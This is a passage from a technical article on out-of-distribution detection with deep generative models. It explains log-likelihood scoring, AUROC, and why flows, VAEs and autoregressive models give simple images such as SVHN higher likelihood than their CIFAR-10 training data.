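# Density-based out-of-distribution detection and the regularisation of likelihoods over continuous inputs

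## How a density model is used to flag unusual inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as a machine-learning system's training data. One long-standing approach fits a density model, a statistical model of how probable different inputs are, to the training data. The detector then flags any input to which the model assigns low density. This approach needs only normal data, without class labels or examples of OOD inputs.

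Deployed systems need a check for unusual inputs because an ordinary classifier divides all of its probability among the classes it knows, whatever the input. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, recall an example from earlier work in which rotating a handwritten digit made a network predict a different digit with high confidence. A density model could screen inputs to such a network and block the prediction when an input lies where training examples were scarce. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, name autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as applications where the data often shift away from the training examples. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, notes that most models in practical use still cannot output "I don't know".

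### Density, log-likelihood and bits per dimension

A density is probability per unit of volume. Suppose a measurement is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1 metres. Its density in that range is 10 per metre, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. In centimetres, the range runs from 0 to 10 and the density is 0.1 per centimetre. So a density can exceed 1, and its value depends on the units. A probability comes from integrating the density over a region, not from its value at a single point.

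The log-likelihood of an input is the logarithm of the density that a trained model gives to it, or of the probability if the data are discrete. Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. Papers on images usually flip the sign and divide by the number of input values, $D$, which gives bits per dimension:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 P(x)}{D} = -\frac{\ln P(x)}{D \ln 2}.$$

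Lower means more likely under the model.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each an integer from 0 to 255. A model that treats all values as equally likely gives every image the probability $256^{-3072}$, which is 8 bits per dimension, or 24,576 bits (17,035 nats) for the whole image. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) reported 3.00 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, or 9,216 bits (6,388 nats) per image. A lossless compressor built on that model would need about 3 bits for each colour value instead of 8. A difference of only 0.1 bits per dimension adds up to 307 bits over the whole image, a factor of roughly $10^{92}$ in probability.

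All of this assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 255. Many programs rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, which shrinks every axis 256-fold and so multiplies the density by 256 once per dimension. The log-density rises by 24,576 bits. An image at 3.00 bits per dimension now has a log-density of *plus* 15,360 bits, or 10,647 nats, and the conversion becomes

$$\text{bits per dimension} = 8 - \frac{\ln p(x)}{3072 \ln 2}.$$

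Integer pixels set another trap. A continuous density can place an ever narrower spike on each whole number, and its likelihood then grows without limit, even on test images. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, explain the usual cure, dequantisation: add random noise $u$, uniform between 0 and 1, to every pixel value and fit the density $q$ to the noisy images. Each original image $x$ then owns a cube of side 1, and the probability of that image is the integral of the density over its cube, $Q(x) = \int q(x+u)\,du$. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

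$$\mathbb{E}_u[\log q(x+u)] \le \log Q(x),$$

so the average log-density of the noisy copies is a lower bound on the log-probability of the original. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) still describes this as standard practice.

The bound can make a model's score worse. *PixelCNN++* (2017) reports 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 for a model with discrete pixel probabilities and 3.11 for the same model with added noise. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) therefore warns that comparisons with discrete models put continuous ones at a disadvantage. This matters mostly for comparing models, and less for a detector, which ranks inputs under a single model.

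### Bishop's threshold rule

The detection rule goes back to Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Bishop was concerned with industrial neural networks, whose users had trouble showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and the worked application was the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. The anomaly score, in the notation of *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024), is the negative log-likelihood:

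$$S(x) = -\log p(x).$$

To flag unusual inputs, one fits a density model $p$ to normal data, computes the log-likelihoods of held-out normal examples, and chooses a threshold that most of them exceed. The detector flags any input whose log-likelihood falls below the threshold. With 10,000 held-out images and a tolerance of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the 500th lowest log-likelihood. This roughly fixes the false-alarm rate as long as normal data stay the same, but not the share of outliers the detector catches, because no outliers were used to set the threshold.

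The rule nevertheless depends on an assumption about outliers. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, describe it as a test of whether an input came from the distribution of normal inputs or from an outlier distribution with the same density everywhere. The likelihood ratio is then $p(x)$ divided by a constant, which ranks inputs in the same order as $p(x)$, so the test reduces to a threshold on $p(x)$. This rule is optimal if outliers really are spread evenly.

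In Bishop's own test, as Morningstar and colleagues describe it, the model learned four classes of data and the detector picked out a fifth. Each input had only 16 features, compared with 3,072 values in a small colour image. Morningstar and colleagues suspect that the detector succeeded because of this low dimension or by luck.

### Where the likelihood comes from

For high-dimensional data, $p$ is a neural network. The basic training method is maximum likelihood, which minimises the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training examples. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this recovers the true distribution. But Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, point out that with a finite training set, a sufficiently flexible model without any regularisation converges on spikes at the training examples and gives zero density to every new example. An explicit penalty, added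 noise or the structure of the network has to prevent this. Model families differ in how they keep the total probability equal to 1, and that determines what kind of number the "likelihood" is.

Autoregressive models split an image into a sequence of values and predict each from those before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

Van den Oord and colleagues' model scans the image row by row, predicting each pixel's red value, then green given red, then blue given both. Each prediction is a list of 256 probabilities that sum to 1, so the product of the predictions is a proper distribution over images. The likelihood is exact, and because it is a probability of the integer pixel values rather than a density, the model needs no dequantisation. Generating an image takes one step per value, but scoring an existing image is fast because all its values are already known,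 so the network can make its predictions in parallel.

A normalising flow is an invertible network $f$ that maps an image $x$ to a vector $z$ of the same size, trained so that $z$ looks like draws from a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of $x$ follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

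The first term is the Gaussian log-density at the point to which $f$ maps the image. The second corrects for stretching. If $f$ multiplies a single number by 3, an interval of length 1 in $x$ covers length 3 in $z$, so the density at $x$ is three times the density at the corresponding $z$. In many dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, measures the same change in volume. Computing it for an arbitrary network takes a lot of computation, so designs such as RealNVP and Glow use coupling layers. A coupling layer copies one half of the input unchanged and uses it to compute how to scale and shift the other half. The Jacobian is then triangular, and its log-determinant is the sum of the log-scales. The resulting density is exact, but for dequantised images it still gives only a bound on the discrete probability. Much of the theoretical work on density detectors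 concerns flows because both terms can be inspected.

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) describe an image as the noisy output of a decoder network applied to a short hidden code $z$. The likelihood requires an average over every possible code, $p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$, and that integral is out of reach. An encoder network therefore proposes a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over plausible codes for each image, and training maximises

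$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \le \log p(x).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises codes that stray from the prior distribution $p(z)$. Together they give a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and Duarte and colleagues caution that the gap between the bound and the true value can be large. The gap is also a problem for detection because it depends on how well the encoder handles each image, and nothing in training ensures that it handles out-of-distribution images well. A low bound may therefore reflect a poor encoding rather than a low likelihood.

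In an energy-based model, the network outputs a single number $E(x)$, the energy, which is low for realistic inputs:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-E(x')}\,dx'.$$

Almost any network can serve as $E$. Bond-Taylor, Leach and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Generative Modelling*, note that even a standard classifier defines an energy, as minus the logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated class scores. However, $Z$ is an integral over all possible images, which nobody can compute for a large network. Training avoids computing it by lowering the energy at data points and raising it at samples from the model, though generating those samples requires a slow random search. The log-likelihood is therefore unnormalised, known only up to a constant. Bishop's rule still works, because the constant is the same for every input and doesn't affect the ranking, but bits per dimension can't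 be calculated without knowing the constant.

Diffusion models add Gaussian noise to an image in small steps until nothing else is left, and train a network to predict the noise so that it can reverse the process. The training loss, with suitable weights, gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, much as in a VAE. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also take a second route. They turn the random process into a deterministic one, the probability-flow differential equation $dx/dt = f(x,t)$, with the same distribution at each moment. Following an input along it from time 0 to the pure-noise end at time $T$ yields

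$$\log p_0(x(0)) = \log p_T(x(T)) + \int_0^T \nabla\cdot f(x(t),t)\,dt.$$

This is the change-of-variables formula again, with the stretching accumulated continuously. The result is exact except for errors from the numerical solver and from the random estimate of the divergence $\nabla\cdot f$. Some experiments use neither quantity. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, for example, scores images by a single denoising step. "Diffusion likelihood" can therefore mean three different things in the detection literature.

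### Scoring a detector

To evaluate a detector, researchers give it a mixture of normal and OOD inputs and compare the anomaly scores. Take five inputs, with made-up scores in bits per dimension:

| Input | Source | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| A | normal | 2.9 |
| B | normal | 3.3 |
| C | OOD | 3.5 |
| D | normal | 3.8 |
| E | OOD | 4.6 |

The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random normal one. Two OOD inputs and three normal ones make six pairs. E scores higher than all three normal inputs, and C scores higher than A and B but not D, so five of the six pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure below 50% means that the detector tends to score normal inputs higher than OOD ones. The name refers to the curve that plots the true positive rate (the share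 of OOD inputs flagged) against the false positive rate (the share of normal inputs flagged) as the threshold is lowered. The area under that curve is also 5/6.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same whether they are expressed in nats, in bits per dimension or as raw energies. It also averages over every possible threshold, but a working system has to use just one. Many papers therefore also report the false positive rate at a fixed detection rate, usually 95%. With two OOD inputs, detecting at least 95% means detecting both, so the threshold must fall to 3.5. This wrongly flags D, one of the three normal inputs, giving a false positive rate of one in three. Some papers treat normal data as the positive class, so their false positive rate is the share of outliers accepted when 95% of normal inputs are accepted. On the same five inputs, accepting A, B and D means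 also accepting C, one of the two outliers, so this rate is 50%.

Neither metric accounts for how rare outliers are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, and a detector flags 95% of outliers and 5% of normal inputs, only about 2% of the inputs it flags will be OOD.

### The standard dataset pairs

Most experiments train a density model on one public image collection and use the test images of another as the outliers. The most common pair is CIFAR-10 against SVHN. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of object, such as dogs, horses and trucks, and SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street photographs. Both consist of 32 by 32 colour images, so one model can score either. A similar pair, in 28 by 28 greyscale, is FashionMNIST against MNIST, with clothing as the normal data and handwritten digits as the outliers. Nalisnick and colleagues also train on CelebA, a collection of celebrity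 faces, with SVHN as the outliers, and on ImageNet, a much broader collection of photographs, with SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred different classes. Pairing the two makes a harder test because the outliers look much like the normal images.

The order within a pair matters, since a detector that fails when CIFAR-10 is the normal data may succeed when SVHN is. Image collections also differ in how they were processed. Van den Oord and colleagues found their small ImageNet images harder to compress than CIFAR-10, partly because the ImageNet images were less blurry, and they suspected that the CIFAR-10 images had been resized with a different algorithm. A density over pixels is affected by such differences as well as by what the images show. People can easily tell the main pairs apart, but when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow,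 a VAE and an autoregressive model on CIFAR-10, all three gave SVHN's house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, a result now known as likelihood inversion.

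## Why simple images can get higher likelihood than the training data

Nalisnick and colleagues reported a large likelihood inversion. Their main model was a version of Glow small enough for a single GPU. The table gives its average scores in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
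| Test images from the same collection | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Foreign collection (SVHN; MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| One constant value throughout | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixel values | 15.773 | 8.686 |

SVHN images score 1.075 bits per dimension higher than the CIFAR-10 test images, or about 2,290 nats for a whole image. The entire histogram of SVHN scores is shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers can't explain the gap. RealNVP, another flow, behaved the same way. A Glow trained on CelebA also gave SVHN the higher likelihood. One trained on ImageNet gave SVHN a much higher likelihood than its own test images, and gave the two CIFAR datasets a modestly higher one. SVHN scored higher than CIFAR-10 at every stage of training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows changed almost nothing.

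The last two rows of the table show the extremes. A plain grey image gets a far higher likelihood than any photograph. Random pixels take almost 16 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, about twice as many as under a model that treats all values as equally likely. A threshold on likelihood therefore catches noise but misses images that are simpler than the training data.

The effect also runs in only one direction. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) measured Glow's AUROC in both directions. It was 5.5% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the outliers, and 99.1% with the roles swapped. For FashionMNIST against MNIST it was 13.3%, and 99.96% for the reverse. Flipping the sign of the score would fix the first case in each pair but ruin the second. The problem persists with flow matching, a newer way of training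 continuous flows. *FlowGuard* (2026), which applies flow matching to network traffic, warns that users must calibrate the direction of the likelihood for each dataset and model.

### The argument from variances

Nalisnick and colleagues first looked for the cause in the two terms of the change-of-variables formula. The latent density was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, roughly as one would hope, but the volume term, the log-determinant of the Jacobian, was much higher for SVHN and outweighed this difference. They then trained a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers shift values without rescaling them, so the volume term is the same for every image. SVHN still had the higher likelihood, so although a difference in the volume term can produce the inversion, it isn't necessary.

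Their explanation expands the model's log-density to second order around a point $x_0$. If the normal data $P$ and the outliers $Q$ both have their mean at $x_0$, the first-order terms cancel and

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p_\theta(x_0)\,(\Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P)\big\}.$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model's density, $\Sigma_Q$ and $\Sigma_P$ are the covariance matrices of the two collections, and $\nabla^2$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. Where the log-density curves downwards, as at the top of a hill, tightly clustered points have a higher average log-density than widely spread points with the same centre.

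For the constant-volume Glow, the curvature reduces to one squared weight per colour channel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the variances summed over all pixels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN's three channels, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The predicted lead of SVHN is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the latent Gaussian and the $\alpha$s depend on the network's weights. Squares can't be negative, so SVHN leads whatever the weights are. In the words of Nalisnick and colleagues, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The argument also led to a prediction that they could test: pulling all pixels towards mid-grey shrinks the variance and should raise the likelihood. It did, for both collections.

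The argument relies heavily on approximation. The expansion is accurate only near $x_0$, and real photographs are far from the average photograph. The means of the two collections are only roughly equal, differing by up to 38 of the 256 levels at some pixels. The formula applies only to the constant-volume model. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, add that it implicitly treats the latent density and the Jacobian determinant as the same across datasets, although both differ considerably when measured. The formula also sums the variance of each pixel separately, so rearranging the pixels of every SVHN image in the same way would not change the prediction, even though it would destroy all the smooth patches.

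### The entropy identity

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, gave an explanation that needs no expansion and no assumption about the type of model. Take the average log-likelihood of the outliers, and multiply and divide by their own density $q$ inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log \frac{p_\theta}{q}\right] + \mathbb{E}_Q[\log q] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - H(Q).$$

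The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$ is zero if the model $P_\theta$ matches $Q$ exactly and positive otherwise. The entropy $H(Q)$ is the average negative log-density of $Q$ under itself, which is low for simple, repetitive data. The same step works for the normal data $P$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

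A detector needs the left-hand side to be positive. Training on $P$ makes $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$ small, which helps. But if the outliers have much lower entropy than the normal data, the last two terms can outweigh the others.

Suppose $P$ is a standard Gaussian in every dimension, the model fits it perfectly, and $Q$ is a Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation. In each dimension, the model's log-density at a value $x$ is $-x^2/2$ plus a constant. The average of $x^2$ is 1 under $P$ and 0.25 under $Q$, so the average log-density, leaving out the constant, is $-0.5$ under $P$ and $-0.125$ under $Q$. $Q$'s average is therefore 0.375 nats higher per dimension. The identity gives the same difference, since $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$ is 0.318, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$ is 0, and $H(Q) - H(P)$ is $-\ln 2$, or $-0.693$. Over the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10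 image, the gap is about 1,150 nats, and more data or better training would not reduce it because the model already fits $P$ perfectly.

Even when outliers have a higher average log-likelihood than normal data, the values for individual inputs could still overlap a lot. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem bound this overlap with Chebyshev's inequality. If the averages differ by $\mu$ and the variances of the two log-likelihoods add up to $\sigma^2$, a random outlier has a higher likelihood than a random normal input with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the Gaussian example, $\sigma^2$ is 1,632 and $\mu$ is 1,152, so the probability is at least 99.8% and the AUROC is practically zero. The outliers here lie closer to the density's peak than normal data ever do, a difference that the concept of typical sets addresses.

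Swapping the roles removes the problem. A perfect model of the narrow Gaussian has log-density $-2x^2$ plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, this averages $-0.5$ on the narrow Gaussian's own data and $-2$ on the wide Gaussian, so the outliers score 1.5 nats lower per dimension. CIFAR-10 and SVHN show the same asymmetry.

The 0.375 nats depend only on the ratio of the widths, so a direction in which the data hardly vary counts as much as one in which they vary widely. In photographs, the differences between neighbouring pixels provide thousands of these low-variance directions. Duarte and colleagues attribute the inversion in flows to such directions dominating the likelihood.

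Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, changed the entropy directly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, and added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and approached 100% once the standard deviation passed about 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as that figure suggests, a standard deviation of 0.01 is between two and three of the 256 levels. The variance argument doesn't predict this reversal, because noise of that size adds only 0.1 to SVHN's summed variances, which stay far below those of CIFAR-10. Strictly, though, the argument doesn't cover this version of Glow.

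The entropy identity predicts the reversal at nearly the right noise level. Since a divergence is never negative, no model can give data an average log-likelihood above the negative of their entropy. The entropy of a noisy image is at least that of the noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.7 levels, or 0.0105 on the unit scale, has an entropy of 3.48 bits per value, just above the 3.464 bits per dimension that Nalisnick's Glow achieves on CIFAR-10 test images. At this noise level or higher, noisy house numbers must have a lower average log-likelihood than those test images under any model that does at least as well on CIFAR-10 as this Glow, whatever the model has learned about house numbers. Kim and Yoon prove a slightly tighter bound that also counts the entropy of the clean images.

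### What the identity leaves open

The identity is exact for any model and any two distributions with finite divergences. It shows that a good fit to normal data does not guarantee detection, because even a perfect model ranks $Q$ above $P$ on average whenever $H(P) - H(Q)$ exceeds $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$. Whether CIFAR-10 and SVHN meet this condition has to be established separately. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem infer that CIFAR-10 has higher entropy because its images are more complex, but they did not measure either entropy, which is difficult in thousands of dimensions. They also note that if the two collections had no images in common, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give SVHN a density of zero and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$ would be infinite. Real models do not give SVHN zero density, so imperfect fit probably contributes to its higher likelihood.

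In Nalisnick's experiments, SVHN's 2.389 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model is the sum of $H(Q)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$. A Glow trained on SVHN itself reached 2.057, so $H(Q)$ can't be higher than that, and the divergence must be at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 700 nats per image. The likelihood therefore does include a large penalty for SVHN being out of distribution, but the other terms outweigh it. No comparable calculation is possible for CIFAR-10. Its 3.464 is $H(P)$ plus $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$, and a trained model gives only an upper limit on the entropy, so it is unknown how much of the inversion comes from entropy and how much from poor fit.

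The entropies of the two collections depend only on the data, so changing the network's architecture doesn't affect them. If such a change reverses which collection gets the higher likelihood, it must do so through its effect on the divergences.

### How a coupling layer scores an image

Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of outliers, another density exists that matches it on the training points and is arbitrarily high on the outliers. Both have the same training likelihood, so which one a model learns depends on its *inductive biases*, meaning the solutions that its architecture and training procedure favour.

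In RealNVP and Glow, that bias comes from the coupling layers. A mask decides which pixels a layer copies ($x_{\text{id}}$) and which it shifts and scales ($x_{\text{change}}$):

$$y_{\text{change}} = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big) \odot \exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big).$$

A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the log-scale $s$ from the copied pixels alone. Larger log-scales raise the volume term, so training tends to increase them, but they also magnify whatever remains after the shift and push the latent vector out to where the Gaussian density is low. A large scale therefore raises the overall likelihood only if the shift cancels the pixel almost completely, which happens when $-t$ accurately predicts $x_{\text{change}}$.

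If the layer's output goes straight to the latent Gaussian, a single value with prediction error $e$ contributes $s - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2\exp(2s)$ to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. This contribution reaches its maximum, $-\ln|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}$, when $\exp(s) = 1/|e|$. Halving the error therefore adds 0.69 nats for every value in the image. In effect, an image gets a high likelihood when its hidden pixels are easy to predict from the visible ones.

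With the usual checkerboard mask, each hidden pixel has visible neighbours on all sides, and in almost any image neighbouring pixels have similar colours. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP on images of clothing and found that it predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well, without having been trained on any. The scales were largest in backgrounds and large patches of one colour, where the prediction is trivial. SVHN has more of these patches than CIFAR-10, so it gets a higher likelihood. Glow and RealNVP also mask by channel after rearranging the image, but the rearrangement puts neighbouring pixels into different channels, so the task remains much the same.

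A second mechanism appeared when a horizontal mask removed the neighbouring pixels, so that each layer predicts the top half of the image from the bottom half or the reverse. The first layer predicted badly, as expected, but the second and third were nearly perfect, even for digits. A network trained on clothing could not predict the top of a 7 from its lower half alone, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this *coupling-layer co-adaptation*. It works on any image and does not depend on what the image shows.

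### What changes to the masks and networks gained

If these two shortcuts cause the inversion, blocking them should weaken it. Kirichenko and colleagues tried a cycle mask, which predicts each quarter of the image from the previous quarter, so that information from one quarter has to pass through several layers before it returns to that quarter. They also tried a bottleneck, which reduces the signal inside the network that computes $s$ and $t$ to between 10 and 100 dimensions for FashionMNIST and between 30 and 150 for CelebA.

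| Flow | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CelebA against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | MNIST higher | SVHN higher |
| Horizontal mask | MNIST higher on average, by less | SVHN higher on average, by less |
| Cycle mask | FashionMNIST higher on average | SVHN slightly higher |
| Bottleneck | FashionMNIST higher | SVHN slightly higher |

On greyscale images, narrowing the bottleneck lowered the likelihood of MNIST but did not change that of FashionMNIST. With a bottleneck of only 10 dimensions, the predictions for a digit began to look like clothing. This is good evidence for the mechanism. On colour images, the changes reduced the likelihood gap but did not close it, so they are only a partial remedy.

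Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of one image collection and lower that of another. It separated the two cleanly, so a lack of capacity does not explain why simple images can get higher likelihood than the training data. A third collection could still score as high as the normal data, however. Flows also learn something about content from ordinary training. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the latent values for the centre of an SVHN image with random ones, a flow trained on CelebA generated a face there. The published version of their paper leaves open how a model so dependent on local detail can generate images that resemble its training data.

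### The same ranking in other models

Coupling layers explain how one family of flows comes to assign higher likelihood to simple images than to its training data, but VAEs and autoregressive models such as PixelCNN do the same without coupling layers. Local detail dominates their likelihoods too, at least in the models that researchers have analysed.

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, built a PixelCNN that predicts each pixel only from others at most three rows or columns away. Trained on CIFAR-10, it reached 3.25 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 3.12 for a full model. Both models scored 2.13 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Modelling larger structure therefore improved the CIFAR-10 score by 0.13 bits per dimension, while the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was about one bit. Even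 if modelling that structure doesn't help at all on SVHN, the improvement is far too small to give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, found that Glows trained on different datasets ranked images by likelihood in almost the same order. The rank correlation was above 0.96 for every pair of models, including those trained on SVHN and on CIFAR-10. Glows limited to patches of 8 by 8 pixels also gave almost the same order as full ones. In another test, they combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image, which carry its overall texture, with the phases of a second, which carry the recognisable shapes. The hybrid's likelihood correlated strongly with that of the image that supplied the texture (above 0.8) and hardly at all with that of the image that supplied the shapes (below 0.05).

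Their most informative experiment replaced Glow's convolutional networks, which process small neighbourhoods, with fully connected ones. Trained on FashionMNIST, the new model had a much worse likelihood, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, yet its AUROC against MNIST rose from 15% to 81%. Since the entropies of the two datasets had not changed, the identity implies that the model's divergence from FashionMNIST grew by 1.9 bits per dimension and its divergence from MNIST grew by even more. The entropy gap between the datasets therefore does not make inversion inevitable, and a better likelihood on test images does not imply a better detector.

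An explanation based only on coupling layers or convolutions is too narrow. Osada and colleagues tested five kinds of flow, including two invertible residual networks without coupling layers. They made CIFAR-10 images simpler by averaging blocks of pixels, or more complex by adding noise. Simpler images had higher latent density in all five flows, and the volume term also rose in the flows where it could vary.

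Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found the same order from simple to complex *within* the CIFAR-10 test set. The rankings from PixelCNN++ and a diffusion model had a rank correlation of 0.89. They then trained Glow on a single image, the one to which the full model assigned the lowest likelihood. At two points in training, its ranking of the test images had correlations of 0.89 and 0.84 with that of a Glow trained on the whole dataset. An abundance of simple training images therefore can't be the explanation. The one exception was the image encoder DINOv2, whose ranking had almost nothing in common with those of the generative models. Lu and colleagues attributed this to CIFAR-10's low resolution. The scores for such encoders are not normalised densities, so they are weaker evidence than those for Glow and PixelCNN++. Why so many networks give simple images higher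 scores remains an open question.

### How little the class label counts

Knowing what an image shows is worth very little in likelihood. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, split the joint log-likelihood of an image $x$ and its label $y$ into two parts. The first, $\log p_\theta(x)$, is the log-likelihood of the image alone, and the second, $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, is that of the label once the image is known.

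A model that gives each of $C$ classes the same probability loses only $\ln C$ nats on the second part, or 2.3 nats with ten classes. At 3.47 bits per dimension, the first part is about 7,400 nats for a CIFAR-10 image. A slight improvement in predicting textures therefore raises the likelihood more than perfectly predicting whether the image shows a dog or a truck.

In their experiments, a Glow with one latent Gaussian per class reached 3.47 bits per dimension but classified only 56.8% of test images correctly. Adding a classification loss raised the accuracy to 83.2% but worsened the likelihood to 3.54 bits per dimension. This difference of about 150 nats per image is many times the most that the labels could have contributed.

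A class-conditional generative model can classify an image confidently even when the image's likelihood differs little between classes. If the log-likelihood is 13.8 nats higher under the right class than under each of the nine others, the right class has a probability of 99.999%. (Fetaya and colleagues give the figure as about 6, using base-10 logarithms.) Log-likelihoods vary far more than this from one image to the next. When Fetaya and colleagues scored test images under the right class and under the most likely wrong one, the histograms were too similar for a threshold to detect the wrong labels. Blending two photographs from different classes also produced images with a higher likelihood than the originals. On MNIST, blends of two digits scored much lower than real digits, so the failure depends on the data as well as the training objective.

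### The influence of the prior

The training data also do not determine the latent distribution, or prior. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) replaced the usual single Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians placed far apart. They argued that if the data form separate clusters and the prior is a single connected region, a smooth invertible map has to stretch part of that region across the empty space between the clusters, which gives outliers there a high density. In a two-dimensional example with two clusters, points in the gap had an average log-likelihood of −4.87 under the single Gaussian, close to the −3.25 of the real data. With a two-component prior, the average for those points fell to −40.11.

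The image experiment used two FashionMNIST classes, trousers and sneakers, as training data, and each class was assigned its own Gaussian beforehand. The table shows the average *negative* log-likelihood of MNIST digits in nats, so higher numbers mean the digits are less likely.

| Training data and prior | VAE | Glow |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes, one Gaussian | 1,648 | 1,372 |
| Trousers only, one Gaussian | 1,977 | 1,792 |
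| Sneakers only, one Gaussian | 1,578 | 1,595 |
| Both classes, two Gaussians | 2,822 | 2,680 |

The two middle rows test whether the digits' likelihood falls just because each Gaussian covers more uniform data. Training on one class alone barely lowered it, so most of the drop came from separating the Gaussians. Moving them further apart lowered the digits' likelihood but had relatively little effect on the clothing's. This is a practical example of Kirichenko's theorem, since the models fit the normal data about equally well but assign the outliers log-likelihoods that differ by over a thousand nats.

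The method did not work as well on more complex data. Whole CIFAR-10 classes were too varied, so Kamoi and Kobayashi used one cluster of similar images from each of two classes. The mixture lowered the likelihood of SVHN under a VAE but had only a small effect on Glow. Covering a full dataset would take many clusters, each compact and far from the others.

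## High density with almost no probability

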